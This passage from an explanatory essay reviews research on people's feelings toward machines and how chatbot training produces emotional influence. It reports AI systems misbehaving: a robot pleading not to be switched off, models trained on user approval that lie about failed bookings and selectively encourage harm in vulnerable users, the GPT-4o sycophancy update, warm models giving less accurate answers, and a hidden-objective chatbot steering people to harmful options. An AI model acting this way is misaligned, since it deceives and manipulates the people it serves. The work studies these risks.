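Zadro and her colleagues took this as evidence of a primitive reaction to the slightest hint of exclusion, which occurs before people consider who is responsible. A less dramatic explanation is that answers to the questions about belonging and control partly reflect how often players got the ball, regardless of who threw it. Excluded players may also be bored or annoyed. If these factors account for most of the effect, the result reveals little about whether people treat computers as social partners. Cyberball would also be weaker evidence that rejection by people hurts, because part of what it measures would be unrelated to anyone's attitude toward the player.

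*Who Ignores You Matters*, a preregistered workplace study, suggests that attitudes affect how people respond to exclusion. In a manufacturing setting, 117 people were included or ignored by a coworker that was a human, a humanoid robot or an industrial robot. Being ignored threatened their sense of belonging and self-esteem most when the coworker was human and least when it was an industrial robot. Participants tended to attribute exclusion by a human to personal reasons, such as dislike, and exclusion by a robot to a mechanical or programming problem.

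The two findings are compatible if participants care very little about the human players in Cyberball. Those players are unseen strangers, so replacing them with a program makes little difference. A colleague's coldness is better evidence of what he thinks of you than a stranger's, while a robot's failure to respond is no evidence of that kind. If this is right, the gap between people and machines should be wider for friends and partners. No experiment has tested that, and rejection by a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year might also hurt more than exclusion by a program that throws a ball.

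### Anger, pessimism and guilt

In van Kleef's negotiation experiments, the angry buyer was a computer program, but the sellers believed it was another student. In 2011 Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale and Jonathan Gratch ran a similar negotiation in which participants knew they were dealing with computer agents. The agents displayed anger, happiness or no emotion, either in text or through an animated face. People again conceded more to the angry agents than to the happy ones, and the effect did not depend on whether the emotion appeared in text or on the face.

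People can respond to a machine's displayed anger much as they do to a person's, but this doesn't show that they feel anything about it. A seller who treats a buyer's anger as a clue to the buyer's limit can do the same with a program if he supposes its designers made it display anger when an offer is too low.

Guilt is a better test because it depends more on caring about the other party. In 2016, de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Gratch compared how people felt after playing economic games with humans and with machines. People felt considerably less guilt towards the machines, but just as much envy. Guilt was one of the clearest ways that involvement made people easier to sway, so this result is among the stronger reasons to think people are less vulnerable to machines. But no machine in the games asked for sympathy, and people may feel guilt more readily when a program repeatedly says it is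 hurt.

In a more recent experiment, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026, *The Bots of Persuasion*) had 360 people each talk to one of eight language-model agents about giving to charity. The agents' language was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, in every combination. The agents' overall personality made no difference to people's decisions about donating. Pessimistic agents put people in a worse mood, and people found them less trustworthy and less competent. Even so, people tended to donate more after talking to them.

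Genç and colleagues see a risk that gloomy language could manipulate people into complying by making them feel bad. They may be right, but the evidence is mixed. People who trusted their agent more were also more likely to donate, which should have worked against the pessimistic agents. The study also had no human fundraiser for comparison. In an earlier study they describe, agents that people took to be human brought in more donations, which suggests that appeals may be somewhat less persuasive when people recognise a machine.

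### Pity for a robot

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested what people do when a machine pleads with them. Each of 85 participants, nearly all of them students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities together and then playing a game of questions such as whether the participant preferred pizza or pasta. The researchers told participants they were helping to test a new algorithm, but an experimenter in another room was choosing the robot's replies from a script.

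For half the participants, the script was friendly and full of invented personal details, such as a joke about eating a pizza as big as the robot. For the other half, it was polite but businesslike. At the end, a voice from a loudspeaker told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. In half of each group, the robot then said "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared.

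Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. This is a large difference (Cohen's *h* ≈ 0.85). Several people who left the robot on said they had felt sorry for it or had not wanted to act against its will. Others mentioned curiosity, surprise or a fear of doing something wrong, so pity probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

People who switched the robot off took an average of 10 seconds after a plea, compared with 4.7 without one. Those who heard the plea hesitated longer if the robot had been businesslike (about 14 seconds) than if it had been friendly (about 6). Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the sudden plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot, so hesitation may reflect confusion as much as sympathy. A friendly conversation made people like the robot more but made no significant difference to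 whether they left it on. People who liked the robot more also reported more stress afterwards.

These results show that a machine's plea can change what some people do, even when they have known the machine for only ten minutes. They don't show how the effect compares with that of a person's plea, since there is no human equivalent of the off button. Other experiments that Horstmann and colleagues describe suggest that people easily set aside their sympathy for robots. When researchers repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the victim, every participant went up to the maximum shock, though many showed compassion for the robot. In the corresponding version with a human victim, 40% went that far. In another study, every participant obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer, and most giggled or laughed.

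People can also sympathise with a machine that makes no request of them. *How low can you still go?* (Pagliaro, Teresi and Ballone, 2025) found that people who watched a robot being left out of Cyberball felt worse, and attributed more negative emotions to the robot, than people who watched it being included. *AI Bots Treated as Social Beings* (Abhishek, 2024) reports a similar result from an Imperial College London study with virtual AI players. Participants sympathised with an excluded player and acted protectively towards it, but younger people did so less, which matches the age difference in politeness.

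### Comfort and closeness under an AI label

Emotional support is closer to what companion apps offer. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. In a typical study, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute, and read a reply. A language model wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that their reply came from another person, so any difference between the groups must come from the label.

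When people thought a person had written the replies, they rated them as more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. In the first study, the difference in perceived empathy was *d* = 0.34. The pattern held for several language models and for replies of different lengths. Most of the difference came from replies that emphasised sharing the recipient's feelings or caring about them. Participants who believed that a person had written to them found the reply less empathic if they suspected that the person had used AI.

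In *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*, Neuroscience News reports that people given a choice preferred human contact when they wanted emotional engagement, and that some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply instead of getting an AI reply at once.

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated the first study with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found a somewhat larger difference of *d* = 0.47 among 272 people. This was an unreviewed class project, and the write-up gives two different pairs of averages, but both put the replies labelled as AI above 8 out of 10 for empathy. The label seems to make people value a sympathetic reply a little less, without making them think it unsympathetic. Zhao also found that the label made little difference to whether people felt understood, but more to whether they thought the writer shared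 their feelings and cared.

Closeness follows a similar pattern. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, used a procedure in which strangers get to know each other by answering the same increasingly personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory. Participants answered by text and read what they thought were a partner's answers. Real students had written some of these answers beforehand, and PaLM 2, a Google language model now several generations old, had generated the others. The researchers labelled the partner as human or AI regardless of the true source.

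Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing from nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap. Ratings averaged 4.17 for partners labeled human and 3.72 for partners labeled AI, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Closeness rose during the exchange by about 1.0 under the AI label and 1.2 under the human label. Participants wrote about 8% less to a partner they thought was an AI, but their language was just as personal.

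The study is good evidence that a language model can produce some early closeness in people who have been told what it is, but it has three limitations. The model had written its answers as six invented students with names and biographies, so people may have felt close to a character, as they do when reading a novel. They met the partner only once, for about 15 minutes. Kleinert and colleagues also excluded people with mental health problems, some of whom might respond quite differently.

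### Knowing and feeling

Suppose Maya is about to close a companion app when it displays the message "I'll be so lonely without you." She knows a program produced it, but she still feels a pang of guilt. There are at least three explanations for her guilt, and each may be true of different people.

Reeves and Nass thought that doubting appearances takes effort but accepting them does not, because "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic". Language, conversation and a role normally filled by a person prompt people to follow a familiar social script, which draws their attention away from the fact that nobody is there. On this view, Maya knows that the app is a program but isn't thinking about it when she feels guilty, and a reminder might make the guilt fade.

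Maya might instead respond to the app as people do to fiction. Someone who cries at a film already knows that the characters are played by actors. If Maya's guilt is like this, an AI label will make little difference, because she always knew what the app was. Unlike most fiction, though, a chatbot can make requests of its audience.

Or she might be less sure than she claims. One participant said they left the robot on "because Nao said he does not want to be switched off". People who give such a reason may partly believe that the robot meant it. If so, their feelings fit their beliefs well enough, and the only question is whether the beliefs are true.

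Research using the game Cyberball offers some evidence that believing more strongly in an interaction doesn't always make people report stronger feelings about it. In *The Effect of the Physical Presence of Co-Players on Perceived Ostracism* (Weschke and Niedeggen, 2013), participants found the game more believable when the other players were physically present, but they didn't report feeling any worse when they were left out. Brain recordings did differ between the groups, so the stronger belief had some effect, though not on the distress participants reported.

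The label studies suggest the opposite, since people's beliefs about the source changed how they felt. The change was fairly sensible, because people gave a program almost full credit for registering what they had written, which it can plausibly do, but less credit for caring. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people respond to machines mindlessly, and it suggests that knowing the source is a machine weakens some feelings while leaving others almost intact.

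### What the system has to lose

Leo could lose a friend if he treated Maya badly, but a user has no comparable leverage over a chatbot. Some people think AI systems might have feelings or interests, and these experiments don't rule that out. But the user can't confirm that the system would lose anything by hurting her, so she can't rely on such a loss to restrain it.

The company behind the system does risk losing subscribers and its reputation, which restrains it somewhat, but much less personally than friendship restrains Leo. One user's departure costs a large company very little, and a company that earns money from continued use may profit from the feelings that make it hard for her to leave. Developers can also train a system to be honest and considerate. If they succeed, the user is safer, but her safety depends on their choices and not on anything she could do to the system in return.

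The asymmetry also affects what self-disclosure means. A person who admits to something painful takes a risk, which is one reason for others to trust her. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, PaLM 2's answers to the personal questions contained more self-disclosure than real students' answers, and participants who thought they were reading a human felt closer to the author of the AI's answers. But the students in those answers were invented and had nothing to lose. The romance fraudster's invented debts similarly make it look as if both parties are exposed.

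A partner with nothing at stake can also be an advantage to the user. A chatbot has no mutual friends to gossip to and doesn't get tired of hearing about a divorce. Many people fear its judgement less than a friend's, which can make it easier to talk about something embarrassing. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) write that people increasingly turn to AI for support after a rude comment or a rejection. People who fear judgement less are also less easily hurt by it. If Maya doesn't much care what a chatbot thinks of her, a contemptuous reply from it cannot hurt her as one from Leo could.

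A chatbot's indifference may also limit how much good it does. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, from the University of British Columbia, describes a study in which the university's researchers had some students text a stranger and others chat with a program designed as an ideal supportive friend. Only texting the stranger reduced loneliness over time. Being less judgemental also does not necessarily make a chatbot safer to confide in, since the company running it may keep what the user writes.

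### The sceptic's case

A sceptic could reasonably argue that people's responses to other people carry over very little to machines. The best-known experiment did not replicate. In direct comparisons, people often evoked stronger responses than machines did, as in studies of guilt, exclusion at work, empathy and closeness. Many of the remaining findings come from short laboratory sessions in which participants may have been playing along or reacting to something unfamiliar. On this view, people are courteous to machines out of habit and would stop if it put them at any disadvantage.

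Courtesy explains some of the results, and could well inflate the ratings that people give to a sympathetic reply, whichever label the reply carries. But it does not explain why people report feeling worse after a computer leaves them out of a game, since a courteous person would be more likely to hide it. It also does not easily explain the experiment with the pleading robot, in which everyone got the same polite offer to switch the robot off and almost nobody left it on unless it pleaded. Participants may have guessed that the plea was part of a test, but deference to the experimenter would have affected both groups.

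Politeness to computers seems to have disappeared among the young, which is a further problem for the sceptic. Heyselaar's participants and Horstmann's had almost the same average age, about 23. Heyselaar's showed no sign of politeness to a desktop computer, while nearly a third of Horstmann's who heard a robot plead did as it asked. The studies differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison, but this difference counts against the idea that pity for machines is only good manners.

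A better objection is that people may respond this way because the machines are new to them. Most of Horstmann's participants had never encountered a humanoid robot, and the oldest result, on politeness, is also the one that has faded. Heyselaar expects the same to happen with chatbots. She cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and felt less intimacy with each conversation, and research on robot tutors whose advantage over ordinary teaching had shrunk after three weeks. Those systems were much more limited than current ones, which can hold a varied conversation for months. Some users grieve when a company changes their AI companion, so familiarity does not make everyone indifferent, though these users are also the people most likely to have become attached. The experiments on labels and closeness lasted minutes, so they cannot show which outcome is typical.

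People therefore have real feelings towards machines but don't treat them just like people. They seem to discount a machine's displays of care somewhat and feel much less guilt towards it, while some feelings of comfort and closeness remain largely unchanged when the other party is labelled as an AI. The ratings below are judgements about how strongly each response carries over when people know the other party is a machine.

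| Response | Main evidence | Strength of carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Heyselaar: no difference among 132 mostly young adults; a preprint still finds it in older adults | Absent or weak in the young |
| Hurt at exclusion | Zadro and colleagues: about the same from computers as from strangers; *Who Ignores You Matters*: weaker from robots than from a human coworker | Moderate, though frustration with the game may explain part of it |
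| Concessions to displayed anger | De Melo and colleagues: more concessions to angry agents than to happy ones | Moderate, but may involve little feeling |
| Guilt | De Melo and colleagues: considerably less towards machines than towards humans | Weak |
| Yielding to a plea | Horstmann and colleagues: 13 of 43 left a pleading robot on, against 1 of 42 without a plea | Moderate, with no human comparison |
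| Feeling comforted | Rubin and colleagues: AI label lowers perceived empathy by *d* = 0.34 in one study | Fairly strong, weaker for a sense of being cared about |
| Closeness | Kleinert and colleagues: 3.72 with an AI label, 4.17 with a human one | Fairly strong at a first meeting |

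## How AI systems come to respond to feelings

People find a sympathetic reply less supportive when they think a program wrote it, though they still tend to rate it as empathic. Programs come to write such replies partly because developers intend it and partly as a side effect of training. A system is affectively tuned if its replies fit or change the user's feelings, whether by design or as a side effect.

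### From a message to a reply

Suppose Leo can't sleep and writes to a chatbot at three in the morning. He says that his blood pressure tablets make him feel dreadful and that he can't face another doctor, and he asks, "Surely it would be fine to stop taking them for a while?"

A language model can respond to Leo's mood even though he hasn't said that he is unhappy, because it has learned from a great deal of text how unhappy people write and how others tend to answer them. It doesn't need a separate program for detecting emotions. If he speaks instead of typing, some systems first turn his speech into text, which loses his tone of voice. Others process the sound directly, so a shaky voice or a long pause can also affect the reply.

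Many chatbots also store facts from earlier conversations and add them to later ones, so the model might receive a note that Leo's marriage has just ended. People reveal a lot even when they aren't confiding in the chatbot. Researchers point out in Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response* that someone who asks for quick weeknight recipes may be a working parent, and that a full chat history could form a remarkably rich profile.

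The company running the chatbot usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In it, the company might ask for brief, neutral answers or for the manner of a devoted friend. Names, avatars, emojis and phrases that acknowledge feelings can make a chatbot seem empathic, according to research reviewed in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026). Most of the 21 users Cao and colleagues interviewed thought that a chatbot could understand and help them but could not share their feelings or care about them. Rubin and colleagues found a similar split when they varied the label on a reply.

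Warmth from a person is some evidence of effort and attention. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that language models can sound confident, warm and empathetic whether or not they are competent. So Leo can learn very little from the kindness of a model's reply about whether he can safely stop his tablets.

### How training can reward comfort

A model could answer Leo in many ways, and training makes some answers more likely than others. In the standard method, people compare pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, then learns to give every reply a score, r, so that the scores predict people's choices:

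P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If two replies have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. If one reply scores one point more than the other, it predicts that 73% will choose the higher-scoring reply. The formula contains no term for truth, so accuracy raises a reply's score only if the people comparing replies notice and value it.

Suppose the model drafts two answers to Leo. In reply A, it tells him that he knows his own body and deserves a break, so a few weeks without the tablets will do no harm. In reply B, it sympathises but warns that stopping some of these drugs suddenly is dangerous and that he should ring a pharmacist first. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer A, the reward model might learn to score A, the comforting but wrong reply, at 1.35 and B at 0.50. The difference of 0.85 matches the raters' preference because 1/(1 + exp(−0.85))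 is about 0.70.

Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((rA − rB)/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If the chatbot originally wrote A 20% of the time and B 80%, training with β = 0.5 raises A's share to about 58%, and with β = 0.25 to about 88%. So a moderate preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

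The 70% figure is invented, and careful raters with medical knowledge would probably choose B. But raters judge a reply soon after reading it, and few will learn what happened to someone who followed the advice.

### When users' approval becomes the target

Companies can also train models on users' reactions, such as clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath a reply. This feedback is free, and training on it favours replies that customers like. But a user may be rating a reply just after telling the model what they are afraid of, which paid raters usually haven't done.

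Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what effects such training can have. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the model to favour the kinds of replies that had won approval over those that had not.

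In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, the booking system failed, and users tended to disapprove if they heard about the failure. The others involved advice on whether to try something risky, and questions about politics. The original model almost always behaved well, apart from some of its advice about risks. Within a few rounds, it encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views.

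Williams and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which bad behaviour would be rewarded, so it is hardly surprising that training produced it. More worryingly, when only 2% of the users in the therapy setting approved of harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell them apart by their descriptions, which implied, for example, that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. No one had told the model to look for vulnerable people, but it could get the highest possible score only by treating them differently.

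The safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in conventional safety training reduced harmful behaviour only slightly, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy (flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy) and toxic language often showed no change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

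Williams and colleagues also had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. Taken at face value, this reasoning would make the model a sincere influencer, like Leo in the entitled sulk, whom Noggle's 1996 account excuses. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it is weak evidence of either sincerity or an intention to manipulate.

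No real users took part, and the largest model tested was small by current standards. A real person may also give fewer clues than an invented description designed to suggest dependence, though someone who has confided in a chatbot for months may give many more. Williams and colleagues cite some evidence from real people. In a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, training on human feedback taught models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. That supports the general worry about approval, but not the finding about a vulnerable 2%.

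### When time spent becomes the target

A company might instead reward a model for keeping people in conversation. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) uses game theory to work out what an emotional support chatbot rewarded this way would tell people about their own state.

In their model, each user is either doing badly and would benefit from talking, or doing well and would be better off stopping. The proportion doing badly is p. Users keep talking only if they think there is at least a probability x that they are doing badly. When p is below x, they will stop unless the chatbot gives them a reason to continue. The chatbot knows how each user is doing, and it gains the most by telling everyone who is doing badly the truth while telling a fraction of the others that they are doing badly too. That fraction is:

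(p/(1 − p)) × ((1 − x)/x)

If 20% of users are doing badly and the threshold is 50%, the fraction is a quarter. Of 100 users, the chatbot tells the 20 who are doing badly that they need support, and gives the same message to 20 of the 80 who are fine. A user who receives it has a 50% chance of needing support, which is just enough to keep them talking. The chatbot keeps 40 people talking, while an honest one would keep 20.

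Pahuja and colleagues conclude that these lies increase engagement without making users worse off on average, but this is true only in comparison with a chatbot that tells people nothing useful. Under the payoffs in their model, an honest chatbot would leave users 25% better off in this example, because the 20 who need support would still get it and the other 20 would not waste their time.

Users who judge their own state accurately are harder to mislead. If people judge it correctly 80% of the time, and the chatbot has to stay believable even to those who feel fine, it can lie to only about 6% of the people who are doing well. However, in the model, users know how often the chatbot lies. Real users don't, so they might believe it more often than they should.

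This is theory without data, but the incentive it describes doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Training that rewards longer conversations could also produce a chatbot that answers goodbyes with guilt-inducing messages, even if no designer wrote them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

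OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also reported that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

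Suppose, for example, that the frank reply to Leo scores one point higher than the comforting reply on an accuracy check, but 0.85 lower on user approval. If both signals count equally, the frank reply scores 0.15 higher overall. If approval counts one and a half times as much, the comforting reply scores about 0.28 higher. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse the outcome without anyone deciding that the chatbot should flatter people.

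OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and most of the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the update. This supports the warning from Williams and colleagues that approval can reward bad behaviour that standard tests miss. It doesn't confirm their finding about targeting, since OpenAI described a general change in the model, not one confined to vulnerable people.

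In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users personalise the chatbot more. A few days later it added that it would test for sycophancy before releases and that problems of personality, deception or reliability could block a launch even when users' ratings were good. That last promise addresses what went wrong most directly. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than a quick thumbs-up, because some bad advice has consequences within weeks, but a person can also be content with flattery for years. Personalisation gives users more control, though the experiments on targeted manipulation suggest that fitting replies to individuals can also help a model exploit them.

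### Training a model to be warm

Flattery can also arise when developers want only a kinder tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

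The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher than the original models' on medical questions, 4.9 points higher on general knowledge, and 7.4 points higher on average across all four tasks. The abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions. Even the smaller increases matter, because the original models were wrong on only 4% to 35% of the questions, depending on the task.

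The warm models were less reliable than the originals, and the gap grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness along with their question. The gap was 11 points when users stated a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France. Expressions of anger, happiness or closeness made no significant difference.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. If training had damaged the models generally, they should also have become worse at mathematics and standard knowledge tests, but only the smallest model declined noticeably, on one of the tests. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but this explained very little of the gap in accuracy. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations. These models stayed about as accurate as the originals or became more accurate, so retraining alone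 doesn't explain the errors.

System prompts that asked for warmth had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. A company might therefore do less damage by instructing a model to be warm than by training it to be, though these prompts still lowered one model's accuracy by as much as 14 points when users were mistaken.

It is uncertain why a friendlier style should bring more errors. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so models may have learned from human writing that warmth and agreement go together. Raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training. Under either explanation, the models would be imitating human tact without any concern for the user. The five models are all several generations old, and companies may now use more elaborate training that avoids the problem. But small companies that build companion apps may well use simple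 methods like the ones in this study.

### What flattering advice does to people

A sycophantic reply is harmful only if it affects what people think or do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. Overall, the models did so 49% more often than people did. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. The human figure is 0% because of how the posts were chosen, and some individual readers may well have disagreed with the verdict, but the models' rate is still remarkable.

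The models included GPT-4o and others that newer versions have since replaced, so current rates may differ. *AI Chatbots and Trust* (Schneier, 2026) quotes one reply to a user who had spent two years pretending to his girlfriend that he was unemployed. The model wrote that his actions seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person most people had judged to be in the wrong in one of four conflicts, and read a reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

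| Experiment | Feeling "in the right", sycophantic compared with non-sycophantic | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI label | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects are smaller for real conflicts, as one would expect when people already have firm opinions about them, but still large for a conversation of eight turns. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted them more, and said they were more likely to use the model again. They also judged the two kinds of reply equally objective, as Schneier emphasises, so they could hardly correct for the flattery.

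Since every participant received some advice, the experiments cannot separate the harm of sycophantic replies from the benefit of frank ones. The sycophantic replies may have left people as stubborn as they already were, while the frank ones made them more willing to apologise. It is also unclear whether people acted on their intentions or came back to the model. In the live chats, some participants may actually have been in the right.

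In the experiment that varied style, warm and neutral sycophantic replies did not differ significantly in how much they influenced people. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made no significant difference either. People seem to have been swayed by being told they were right, rather than by warmth. Feeling may still be involved, since being told that one is right can relieve guilt, but this is different from the openness that comes from treating the other party as a friend. Warmth could matter more after months with the same companion, but the experiment did not test this because its encounters were short.

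The same experiment used replies that were warm in tone but declined to endorse what the user had done, so a single reply can be both warm and frank. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether training can reliably produce both across many kinds of question. They suggest rewarding the two together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Their results show that common ways of making models warm have a drawback, but not that every method must have it.

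### Fake friends and deliberate choices

In *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, Erickson (2026) describes a condition in which people trust an AI system that appears supportive but pursues goals at odds with theirs. He lists covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance among the possible harms. He extends Baier's account of trust to companies, because a chatbot's friendly manner is no evidence of goodwill in the company that runs it. Users may therefore give a business the discretion they would give a friend, even though the business gains from using it against them.

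Understanding the user well doesn't remove this problem. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of a chatbot that infers people's values from casual conversation, warns that a system could mirror someone's values perfectly and still act against their interests. A close match may even make such a system more persuasive. In the study, 65% of participants accepted that AI can understand human values, while only 35% believed it can have them.

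A conflict of interest need not lead to exploitation. People have always dealt with friendly parties who have interests of their own. A good salesman remembers his customers' children, and customers buy from him without being fools. The risk of losing subscribers may also give a company a reason to keep its advice honest. Erickson's argument is about what can happen, not how often it does. But customers know that a salesman wants to sell them something, while a person who asks a chatbot about a divorce may have no idea that anyone has paid for part of the answer.

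An operator can create this conflict on purpose. The researchers writing for Inside Retail built a chatbot that wove undisclosed advertisements into its replies, and compared it with one that labelled them and one that had none. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that participants mostly began to see such advertising negatively only after a questionnaire asked them about the products. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that companion apps can turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) uses the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for features that exploit people's impulse to look after relationships to serve the product's interests. Some of these patterns, such as a pop-up that expresses disappointment when a customer cancels, are much older than language models.

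Users can't tell a plea that a designer wrote from one that emerged because similar pleas had kept earlier users talking, but the two need different remedies. Requiring companies to disclose their advertisements or hidden instructions can expose a deliberate choice. It does little about flattery that emerged from training, because the company may not know about it, as OpenAI did not in April 2025. Finding this kind of influence requires testing how the model treats different people, including the few who are most likely to approve of being misled. If a company finds it and keeps the model because users stay longer, that is also a deliberate choice.

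## Emotional influence on choices and beliefs

Suppose Maya and Leo have quarrelled, and Maya asks a chatbot whether she should ring him. The company that runs the chatbot earns more when users turn to it instead of their friends, so the company has instructed it to discourage users from contacting them. The chatbot could tell Maya that she has been through enough and deserves some peace, which makes staying away feel like looking after herself. It could falsely claim that most quarrels heal faster if nobody mentions them. Or it could recommend waiting without giving a reason, and Maya might agree because she assumes it has no reason to mislead her.

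The remark about peace works on Maya's feelings. The false claim could mislead someone who felt nothing, and the bare recommendation works because Maya doesn't know what the company wants. Any of the three might keep her from ringing, so an experiment that only counts decisions can show that a chatbot influences people but not how. The difference matters because emotional detachment would protect her from the remark about peace but not from the false claim or the hidden purpose.

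### A chatbot with a hidden objective

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical problems to discuss with a chatbot. For 117 of them, the problems were emotional: low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. The other 116 had to choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Instead of describing their own problems, participants read a request written by the researchers and tried to take the point of view of the user in it.

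Each problem had four options, one clearly better than the rest. In the emotional problems, the best option was to deal with the situation actively, for instance by taking specific steps and seeking support. The others were to withdraw, vent without trying to solve anything, or blame oneself. In the purchasing problems, the bad options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price and a costly subscription. Participants rated all four options on a ten-point scale, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

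The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4o:

- The neutral chatbot had instructions to give unbiased help for the user's benefit.
- The hidden-objective chatbot earned 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and none for the best one. Its instructions also told it to reason about the user's emotions and the weaknesses that went with their personality.
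- The tactics chatbot had the same instructions and a list of eleven manipulative tactics, such as flattery, guilt trips and false urgency.

Sabour and colleagues counted a harmful shift whenever someone's favourite option changed from the best one to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. Someone who already favoured a harmful option could therefore add to the count without ending up worse off. The number of people who rated the best option highest after the conversation is easier to interpret, and can be calculated by adding two of the paper's categories.

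| Outcome | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional problems: harmful shift | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: best option at the top afterwards | 66% | 37% | 40% |
| Financial problems: harmful shift | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial problems: best option at the top afterwards | 48% | 15% | 16% |

The figures in the table come from the results section and match the supplementary tables. The abstract gives different figures for harmful financial shifts, 62.3% for the hidden objective and 35.8% for the neutral chatbot. The effect is large in both sets of figures.

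These differences are big for a conversation of about ten turns, and they also appeared in a second analysis that accounted for each person making three decisions. However, participants had no friendship or money at stake, so they had little reason to resist advice that sounded sensible. Maya would know things about Leo that no chatbot could tell her. The researchers excluded people who were physically or mentally ill, to avoid distressing them, so the results may not apply to some of the people most likely to turn to a chatbot for comfort.

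### What the tactics added

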